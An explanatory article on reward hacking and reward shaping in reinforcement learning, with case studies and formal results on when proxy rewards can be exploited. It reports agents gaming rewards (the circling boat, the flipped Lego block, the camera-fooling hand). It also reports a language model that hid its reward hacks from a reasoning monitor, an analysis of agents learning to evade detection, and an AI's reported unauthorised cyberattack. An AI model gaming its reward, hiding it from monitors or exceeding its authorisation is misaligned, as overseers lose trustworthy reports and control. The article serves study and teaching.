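# Why hand-designed reward functions get exploited in reinforcement learning, and what reward shaping does about it

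## Rewards, returns and what it means to exploit a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers, recommender systems and language models. The rule that determines how much reward the agent gets is called the reward function. Designers often write it by hand, for example by giving points for reaching a goal and subtracting points for a collision. Agents regularly score well on hand-written reward functions by behaving in ways their designers didn't want, and designers spend a lot of time rewriting the functions. They often try to fix the problem with reward shaping, which means adding extra reward to guide the learning, but the extra reward often causes the same problem.

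### A delivery robot

In a simple example, a robot carries a parcel down a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10. It starts on square 0, and the customer's door is at square 10. The square it stands on is the *state*. At each step it has two *actions*, forward and back (backing up on square 0 leaves it where it is). A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state, such as "always go forward" or "toss a coin". After every action the robot receives a number called the *reward*. It gets 10 for arriving at the door, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step.

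The agent maximises the *return*, the sum of its rewards over the whole run. Designers usually multiply later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once per step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the door gets its reward of 10 on the tenth step, for a return of 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.87. Taking longer lowers the return, so the optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected return, is to walk straight to the door.

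Now suppose the designer wants the robot to learn faster and adds a small bonus for each time it enters square 5, the halfway point. The robot can then step back to square 4 and forward again forever, collecting the bonus every second step and never delivering anything.

| Halfway bonus | γ | Return from delivering | Return from shuttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 3.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.53 | 3.45 |
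| 2 | 0.9 | 5.19 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10.10 | 48.27 |

With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, delivering still earns a higher return than shuttling. With a bonus of 2, shuttling earns more. If the bonus stays at 1 but γ rises to 0.99, distant rewards count for more, and shuttling's return is nearly five times that of delivering, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

The learning algorithm only adds the rewards up, which is easy to miss when reading them one at a time. Read that way, rewards of 10 for delivering and 1 for getting halfway suggest that delivering is ten times as good. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts write rewards for a small grid world and found that they typically read rewards this way, as a judgment of how good each action is in each state.

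### What the designer wants and what the agent gets

The *task metric* is the measure of success the designer cares about, whether or not the agent trains on it. For the robot, it might be parcels delivered per hour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a metric as a score for every policy, and therefore a ranking of all possible policies. A reward function also ranks policies, by their expected return. If the two rankings have different policies at the top, a perfect learner will settle on a policy that is not the best by the task metric.

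A *proxy reward* is a reward that stands in for the task metric during training and may differ from it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this by representing the designer's preferences as a reward r*, which is complex and hard to specify exactly, while the agent optimises an approximation, r̂. Designers often have little choice but to use a proxy, because no sensor measures what they want. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, offer peak acceleration, or its rate of change, as a measurable stand-in for a car's collisions. The two can differ, because hard braking that avoids a crash also produces a high peak.

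*Exploitation*, or reward hacking, is behaviour that earns a high return under the written reward while doing badly on the task metric. (This sense is unrelated to the textbook contrast between exploring new actions and exploiting known ones.) In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to test learning algorithms could count this as a good sign, since the algorithm found a way to earn the reward. It is a failure only by the task metric, so a designer who watches only the training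 reward will miss it, because that reward rises whether or not the arm learns to stack the blocks.

### Why designers seldom reward success alone

For many tasks, the designer could use the task metric itself as the reward, giving 1 for success and 0 for anything else. This is a *sparse reward*, which the agent rarely receives. A *dense reward* arrives at most steps. Booth and colleagues note that rewards that match a task exactly are often sparse, and that practitioners seldom use them because agents struggle to learn from them.

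This is because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. In the plain corridor this does little harm, since a robot that chooses its direction by coin toss reaches the door after 110 steps on average. But if each of the ten moves offered four actions, and all but one of them dropped the parcel and ended the run, a random agent would deliver the parcel about once in a million runs (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). In every other run the reward would be 0 whatever the robot did, so the algorithm would have no basis for preferring one action to another.

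The same difficulty arises in training language models. In one common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, none is above average and the model doesn't change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that used this kind of training on software bugs, where only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The engineers had already fixed the instabilities that ruined earlier runs, but the reward stayed flat, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs when they stopped at step 146.

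A reward too sparse to teach a weak starting policy may be adequate for a stronger one. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training a model on several kinds of puzzle with a reward given only for success. This was enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often before training. The same kind of reward gave little useful signal on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FlowFree, in which the player joins coloured dots, both of which the model almost never solved at first.

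Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish two kinds of sparse reward, one in which few actions earn reward and one in which reward comes late. In their model, an agent issues a series of velocity commands, and most of its reward depends on how close it ends up to a target. Learning speed depends on the hitting probability, the chance that the agent ends up at the target. When its average endpoint starts well away from the target, the learning time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d², where d is the distance in target widths and the width includes the spread of the agent's random exploration. Starting six widths away instead of four multiplies the time by several thousand. Adding spatial dimensions also slows learning exponentially, while adding time steps does not. Late reward only adds a comparatively short phase in which the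 agent, already hitting the target, straightens its path.

The first half of that result looks solid and fits the cases above. The claim that delay is nearly harmless needs more care, because the model tracks only the average update and leaves out noise. Noise is a large part of the usual complaint about late rewards. In the bug-fixing run, for example, the final score could not show which of about ten commands had mattered.

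### Terms, weights and the tuning loop

Designers deal with sparse rewards by adding *reward terms*, each multiplied by a *weight* before being summed. These terms give the learner hints, but designers also add terms because some tasks have several aims. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and passenger comfort, among others. In practice the hints and the real aims end up in the same sum, and it can be hard to tell them apart afterwards. A *heuristic reward* is a dense, hand-written reward of this kind that encodes the designer's beliefs about how to do the task, with no guarantee about the resulting policy.

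Doubling every weight doesn't change which policy is best, because only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio sets a trade-off, such as how much delay to accept for a lower risk of collision, and the task description seldom specifies it. Designers therefore find weights by trial and error, a process known as *reward tuning*. They write down terms and weights, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the terms or weights and train again.

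In the corridor example, an engineer starts with only the delivery reward and finds that the robot learns too slowly. She adds a halfway bonus of 2, trains again, and sees the robot shuttling between two squares. She cuts the bonus to 1, and the robot delivers. Weeks later, a colleague sets γ to 0.99 for a longer corridor, and the robot starts shuttling again. Each of her changes fixed only the failure she had seen, under the settings she was using at the time.

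Shi and Knox write that even experts still commonly design reward functions by trial and error. Knox and colleagues looked for formal documentation of how practitioners judge the quality of a reward function and found none. Anecdotally, designers watch the trained agent, decide whether they like its behavior, and consider which part of the reward might be causing any problems.

### A wrong reward and a reward that is hard to learn from

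A *shaping reward* is extra reward that the designer adds to the task reward to make learning easier. In the classical setting, the original objective remains the criterion for evaluation (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). The halfway bonus is an unsafe shaping reward. The shuttling robot has the same flaw as a well-known boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Some shaping rewards are proven to have *policy invariance*, which means that adding them leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Potential-based shaping is the standard example.

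Without such a proof, even a small reward for a means can lead the agent to abandon the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a three-state example. To get from a common state worth 0 to a goal worth a large amount M, the agent must pass through a stepping stone worth −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state and has to spend a long time there. Suppose the designer's proxy gives M/20 for the stepping stone. If a full circuit takes 100 steps, going for the goal earns roughly M/100 a step under the proxy, while staying on the stepping stone earns M/20. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone permanently, and its true reward averages −1 a step, the worst possible average.

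*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, argues that every added shaping component creates something new to exploit and that sparse rewards are harder to hack. It gives no measurements to support this, but the corridor example is consistent with it, since the delivery-only reward created no loop for the agent to exploit. Sparse rewards can still be exploited, however. If an arm received a single reward for finishing with the red block's bottom face high in the air, it could still earn that reward by flipping the block.

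People often recommend shaping for reward problems in general, but these are of two kinds. A reward can be wrong, meaning that the best policy under it does badly on the task metric. Or it can be right but hard to learn from, so that the best policy is what the designer wants but the agent never finds it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a learner with unlimited time and computing power, which would do the task if the reward were right but misbehave even more reliably if it were wrong.

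Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe an agent that could not make good use of a reward that matched its designer's goal. A simulated bird hunts for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors, and each time it eats one, another appears at a different end. The designer wants the bird to eat worms, so the plain reward is 1 per worm. In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and planned as if what it saw were the whole situation. With the plain reward, it ate at a rate of fewer than two worms per 200,000 steps, while moving at random would have earned it about 1,200. With an extra reward for actions it had not tried recently, the same bird ate about 14,900, compared with about 23,000 for an agent that kept track of where it had already looked.

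The plain reward was the designer's own measure of success, yet training on it gave worse results than random movement. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worms but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward stopped helping once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to foresee a meal from any square. Sorg and colleagues found the weights by computer search, scoring candidates by worms eaten, which automated the tuning a person would otherwise do.

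Policy-invariant shaping can only address the second kind of problem. If flipping the block is the best policy under the task reward, it is still the best policy after shaping. Shaping that isn't policy-invariant might fix a wrong reward or spoil a right one. Either kind may not save tuning, since somebody has to write the shaping reward too, and may need several attempts.

Each kind of evidence on reward exploitation and tuning has limits. A case report can show that an exploit happened, but people write up the striking ones, so a collection of reports can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. Theorems hold for every agent that meets their assumptions, which practical systems often do not. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, though mostly in small simulated tasks. Audits of published reward functions can count flaws but don't show whether any trained agent exploited them.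 In studies of experts, researchers can watch reward tuning as it happens, but with few participants and toy problems. Engineering reports cover systems that somebody needed to work, usually without a comparison run using a different reward.

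## Reported cases of agents exploiting their rewards

### Rewards the agent can collect again

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a boat that circled instead of racing. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a video game in which most players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. It used the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for completing the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing because it assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

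The boat-racing agent found a lagoon off the main route where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 percent above the human average. It also scored more than a boat could by completing the course normally, because it could hit the same three targets for as long as the run lasted instead of leaving each one behind.

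A smaller version of the same failure occurred in robot soccer. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) mentions a robot whose trainers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could. Every touch earned the reward again, while passing or shooting would have sent the ball away. The paper repeats the trainers' account in a few sentences, without reward values or training curves, so the case illustrates the flaw but is weak evidence by itself.

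### A consequence the designers left out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They had already worked on balancing with a simple reward, a punishment whenever the bicycle fell over. Randløv (1998) describes the set-up in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The agent sensed the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The reward was sparse and matched the aim, and with it the agent learned to stay upright for 1,000 seconds after falling about 500 times on average.

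Reaching a goal 1,000 metres away was harder, since an agent that can barely balance will almost never get there by accident. So in their first experiments, the researchers rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned reward on the half of each lap that brought the bicycle closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half. An equal penalty for riding away would have cancelled the reward from each lap.

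In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced reward exploitation on a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent started in the top left corner and earned a reward for reaching the bottom right. They added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, since those moves lead towards the goal, and gave no bonus or penalty for moves left or up. A run ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Going straight to the goal collects about 40 bonuses, while stepping back and forth until time runs out collects about 5,000. Over 50 repetitions of 100 runs each, the agent with the bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it was learning to step back and forth. An engineer who stopped training early might therefore have missed the problem.

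The harm from a loop depends on the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a naive bonus on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for as long as possible. The agent earned the bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. A loop did less damage here because the whole aim is to keep going. But an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned no bonus, because the pole would not have leaned.

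### A measurement in place of the goal

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the arm that flipped a Lego block. The simulated arm had nine joints, three of them in the fingers, and 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and press it onto another. This takes reaching, grasping and accurate alignment, and a clumsy early grasp can make the stacking impossible later.

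The reward that led to the flip included a safeguard against holding the block in the air. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the height of the red block's underside counted only while the arm wasn't touching the block. If a block is the right way up and nothing is holding it, its underside can only be high if the block is resting on something, which was meant to be the blue block. The designer had overlooked that the red block might be upside down. When it is upside down on the table, its underside is one block's height above the surface, which is also where it would be after a successful stack if the two blocks are the same size. The arm could therefore earn about the same reward for a much easier movement.

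Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They say it's easy to miss one of these conditions. A person looking at the table would never need to list them, so one alternative is to use the person's judgment as the reward. OpenAI suggested this for the boat, saying that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

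Human ratings might well have caught the boat's failure, since a burning boat circling a lagoon is easy to recognise as a failure. But a human rating is a measurement too, and agents can exploit it. In another case that Krakovna and colleagues report, people watched through a camera to judge a simulated hand's attempts to grasp an object. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object. This fooled the evaluator because the reward depended on how the scene looked from one angle, rather than on whether the hand had grasped the object.

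### A penalty on the sign instead of the act

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to see how the model reached its result. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task. A model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts, or by no longer writing about them and keeping whatever reward they earned.

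Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how signs of reward hacking changed over the course of training. The frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

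If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features of the solutions, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

Google also did a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalty. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first. There is no such comparison for the boat or the soccer robot. Still, this was one small run that didn't feed into any production model. The comparison also covers only what the model wrote, so the 26% rise could have had another cause, such as the model getting better at finding shortcuts.

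A penalty that applies only when a violation is detected creates a similar incentive, even when it targets the right behaviour. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that gains reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. Breaking the rule increases expected reward whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain is 2 and the penalty is 10. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 3 and the agent does better by obeying. If the agent gets better at hiding violations and the monitor catches only 10%, the expected penalty falls to 1 and the agent does better by breaking the rule.

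Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe, because practice also makes it better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps but leaves the incentive in place. The paper offers this as an explanation of the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. The argument shows what this kind of training can favour, but it can't establish what that model had learned.

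### Which of the flaws came from shaping

Designers added some of these rewards to make a task easier to learn. Others were part of the objective itself or were added later to enforce it.

| Case | Flaw | Origin of the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer robot | Repeatable payment | Shaping: a hint that possession matters |
| Bicycle | Omitted consequence, which made the payment repeatable | Shaping: a hint about direction |
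| Boat | Repeatable payment, in a score standing in for the race | The game's own score; some call it shaping |
| Lego block | Measurable stand-in | An attempt to describe the finished stack, or a hint towards it |
| Language model | Penalty on the sign | A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts |

Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack the potential-based form. The rewards used for the bicycle and the soccer robot are the clear cases.

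Krakovna and colleagues also count the boat as a shaping failure, treating the points for targets as encouragement on the way to the finish. The game's makers may have thought of the targets that way, but OpenAI used the game's score unchanged, and its account mentions no separate reward for finishing. The boat therefore needs a different repair from the cyclist. Without the bonus for riding towards the goal, the cyclist's task would still have had the right aim and would only have been hard to learn, which is the problem policy-invariant shaping is made for. The boat might have had nothing to learn from if the points for targets were removed, so somebody would have had to write a reward for finishing the race before shaping could help the agent earn it.

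The Lego case is harder to classify as a failure of shaping or of the reward for the final outcome. Popov and colleagues normally gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but they also proposed a recipe for shaping rewards in tasks with several stages, and a height reward could belong to either. Krakovna and colleagues use the case as an example of specifying the final outcome wrongly, and they discuss shaping separately. On their reading, policy-invariant shaping could not have prevented the flip.

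Google's penalty was a correction of the kind designers add after they see, or expect, bad behaviour, not a hint about how to do the task. It shows that agents can exploit corrections too.

### How often this happens

These reports can't show how often agents exploit their rewards, because people mostly write up the striking cases. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples and called such behaviour common, but nobody knows how many training runs they were drawn from. Google's percentages are shares of the hacks, so they don't show how often the model hacked.

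The retellings also leave out that both projects produced a working agent after the exploit. Popov and colleagues reported that their arm learned to grasp and stack robustly, from scratch, in fewer than 10 million simulated steps. Randløv and Alstrøm reported solving the whole problem of balancing and riding to the goal. These two cases are therefore better evidence that a hand-written reward may need several attempts than that it will produce a useless agent.

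The collection is also biased towards undercounting, because it includes only exploits that somebody noticed. The burning boat and the circling bicycle were easy to spot. In Google's run, the behaviour became harder to see as training went on, and it took an analysis of the solutions to find it. Cases like that may be common but seldom reported. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published examples whether exploits are more or less common than they appear.

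### Whether "hacking" is the right word

It can seem unfair to say that any of these agents hacked anything, since the boat, for example, was trained to get a high score and did. Krakovna and colleagues largely accept this, and blame the specification of the task instead of the learning algorithm. They point out that a weaker algorithm might never have found the clever solution and might have ended up closer to what the designer intended. By that argument, a weaker algorithm could have missed the lagoon and looked better behaved, although its reward was just as faulty. The specification is the right place to make the repair, because a stronger algorithm would probably have made the boat circle more efficiently.

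An agent's surprising solutions can also be welcome. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They place the two on a spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. That seems too pessimistic for these two examples, because Move 37 helped AlphaGo win, as its designers wanted, while the flip did nothing towards building a stack. Calling the flip exploitation means only that it earned reward without improving the task metric, and needn't imply any intent.

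Language models complicate the defence. The boat's training gave it no information that anyone wanted it to finish, so it could not act on that wish. Baum starts from a case in which a model appears to understand its safety instructions but acts against them anyway. Training may still have rewarded that behaviour, in which case the reward needs fixing. But unlike the agent on the bicycle, the model was given the designer's wishes in plain words.

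## Mathematical results on when a reward can be exploited

Theorists have asked which proxy rewards an agent could exploit. To compare a proxy with the task metric, they assume that the task metric is also a reward function, even if nobody can write it down, and call it the *true reward*. Every policy then has one expected return under the proxy and another under the true reward.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

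*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Switching from one policy in the pair, π, to the other, π′, would then raise the expected proxy return, J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), and lower the expected true return, J_true(π′) < J_true(π). If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, even if some policies tie under one reward but not the other.

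In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true rewards for cleaning these rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy reward is 1 for each.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return | True return if the kitchen is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, the proxy ties two of the policies but never reverses the true order. If it is worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

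With the kitchen worth 2 again, the pair is unhackable for the three fixed policies, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose between them at random. For example, the robot could toss a coin before starting to decide whether to clean only the attic or both the attic and the bedroom. Its expected proxy return would be 1.5 and its expected true return 1.75. Cleaning only the kitchen has a lower proxy return (1) but a higher true return (2).

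Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of rewards is hackable in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same return, or they rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward.) A reward that gives every policy the same return is useless for training, so a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Doubling the true reward preserves the ranking, and so does potential-based shaping, which changes every policy's return by the same amount.

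The theorem holds because return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. For a given policy, let F(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. With these visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward is a direction in which return increases. When two rewards point in different directions, some small step increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can take such a step, and the policies before and after it are a misranked pair.

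The theorem still applies if we exclude bad policies and keep all those within some fixed margin of the best proxy return. It also applies to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small steps in every direction.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its points, so the step may not land on another policy. Skalse and colleagues show that in this case there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. They find one by gradually turning the true reward's direction until two policies tie, stopping before any pair reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that doesn't tie them either preserves the true order or reverses it. The correction hardly matters in practice.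 The larger limitation is that many learning algorithms adjust action probabilities continuously instead of choosing from a fixed list of policies.

### A hackable reward with the right best policy

The delivery robot shows how strict the definition is. With a halfway bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, its best policy is still to deliver, but the rewards with and without the bonus form a hackable pair because they rank two bad policies in opposite orders. Choosing each move by coin toss eventually gets the robot to the door, for a true return of about 0.17 and a proxy return of about 0.57. Shuttling has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 3.45.

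This disagreement might still matter during training. An untrained robot acts much like the coin-tossing one, and it could improve its proxy return by learning to shuttle. If it then stopped trying to go beyond square 5, it would never discover that delivering gives a higher return.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also covers policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they note, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work could ignore small disagreements between the proxy and true rewards, or weight each disagreement by the chance that training would encounter it.

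*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies a related problem, in which the reward is right but the agent trains in a slightly wrong simulator, and relaxes the definition to ignore small disagreements. It counts two policies as misranked only if the gap between them exceeds a tolerance ε both in the simulator and in reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and ruling out misranking requires a tolerance of about 0.09. With γ = 0.99, these figures rise to 100 and about 9. The higher γ therefore raises the required tolerance from about 1% of the highest possible return to about 9%, just as a higher γ made a harmless halfway bonus harmful.

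### Correlation under a reference policy

If nearly every proxy is hackable, the definition can't separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a weaker standard. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with success in the behaviour they have in mind, such as ordinary human driving. Their definition therefore starts from a *reference policy* that represents this behaviour. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They call the proxy hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the two definitions and notes that this one is less strict. For example, the halfway bonus of 1 can't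 be hackable in this sense, because its best policy is to deliver.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the cars were trained to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380.

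Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so this situation barely affected the correlation, which averages over the situations that the reference policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations it doesn't visit. Training on the proxy moves the agent towards high proxy reward wherever it can find it, including in those situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the reference policy:

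true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its reward under the reference policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. It equals the ratio of the new visit frequency to the reference frequency, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. The true gain is then at least 0.19 if χ² is 2, but the bound falls to −0.25 if χ² is 4, so a loss is possible. A policy that spends half its time in a situation where the reference policy spends 1% has a χ² of at least 24, and its proxy gain would have to be nearly 3 before the bound guaranteed any true gain. Subtracting a penalty for χ² from the proxy return during training helps keep χ² small enough for the bound to be useful.

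With such a penalty, the traffic agent's true reward rose to −1,150, about twice as good as the reference policy's. Penalized agents also beat the reference policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' four other environments. However, these results are for the best penalty weight, which the researchers identified using the true reward. The theory can suggest a weight only if the designer knows r. In an ordinary project, the penalty would reduce exploitation, but the designer would have one more weight to tune.

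The penalty also has to cover the states the agent reaches. Developers of language models commonly penalise differences in action choices instead. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, yet leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no form of penalty on action choices alone can give a bound like theirs in general. The difference between the two kinds of penalty disappears for a chatbot that gives a single response, because its actions don't affect what it sees next.

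In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. This gives a tighter bound, which raises the guaranteed gain in the example from 0.19 to 0.20. They also point out that the worst case is unlimited for any action in any state the reference policy never visits. Both bounds therefore exclude policies that do anything the reference policy never does. An excellent but unusual solution, like AlphaGo's Move 37, would receive the same penalty as an equally unusual exploit.

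### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens during training. As before, each policy is a point and each reward is a direction. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and its corners are deterministic policies.

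Training starts inside this shape and moves in the direction that increases the proxy return fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that increases the true return fastest, the true return rises too. Eventually training reaches a wall, beyond which no policy can go, and continues along it in whichever direction still increases the proxy return. Moving in that direction may reduce the true return.

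Suppose the proxy and true directions are 60 degrees apart. Moving one unit along the proxy direction raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees). The path then meets a wall that turns it by 60 degrees. If the path turns away from the true direction, the angle between them becomes 120 degrees, so each further unit raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5. If the wall slopes the other way, the path turns towards the true direction and both returns keep rising. The proxy is equally accurate in both cases, so the shape of the environment determines whether the true return falls.

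Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true directions. The rule stops training when the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum possible rate. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but its theorem states it correctly.) In the example, θ is 60°, so the threshold is about 0.87 times the maximum rate. The proxy return rises at the maximum rate until the path reaches the wall and at half that rate afterwards, so training stops at the wall.

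The rule would also stop there if the wall sloped the other way and the true return were about to rise faster, because the proxy return rises equally in both cases. In the paper's tests, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The guarantee fails if the designer's θ is too small.

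*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for a simpler pattern, in which the expected true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as optimisation of the proxy strengthens, so there is at most one best place to stop. This seems too strong for a theorem that assumes only that the true reward is bounded. If the true reward rose and fell several times as the proxy score increased, the expected true reward could do the same as a policy moved steadily towards higher scores.

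### Whether a learner reaches the bad policy

Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the drop occurs. They generated small environments with random pairs of rewards and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that practically all of these proxies are hackable, yet the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This is good evidence that hackable rewards often do no visible harm, but people don't choose rewards at random, so the rate for hand-written rewards could be quite different.

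One factor is whether the highest proxy scores come from success or from error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as an imperfect measure of the goal and compares how often the goal and the error take extreme values. Selecting for high proxy scores remains useful if extreme success is more common than extreme error, but strong selection can become useless or harmful if extreme errors are more common. The boat-racing agent is an example of harmful selection, since its highest scores came from circling in the lagoon.

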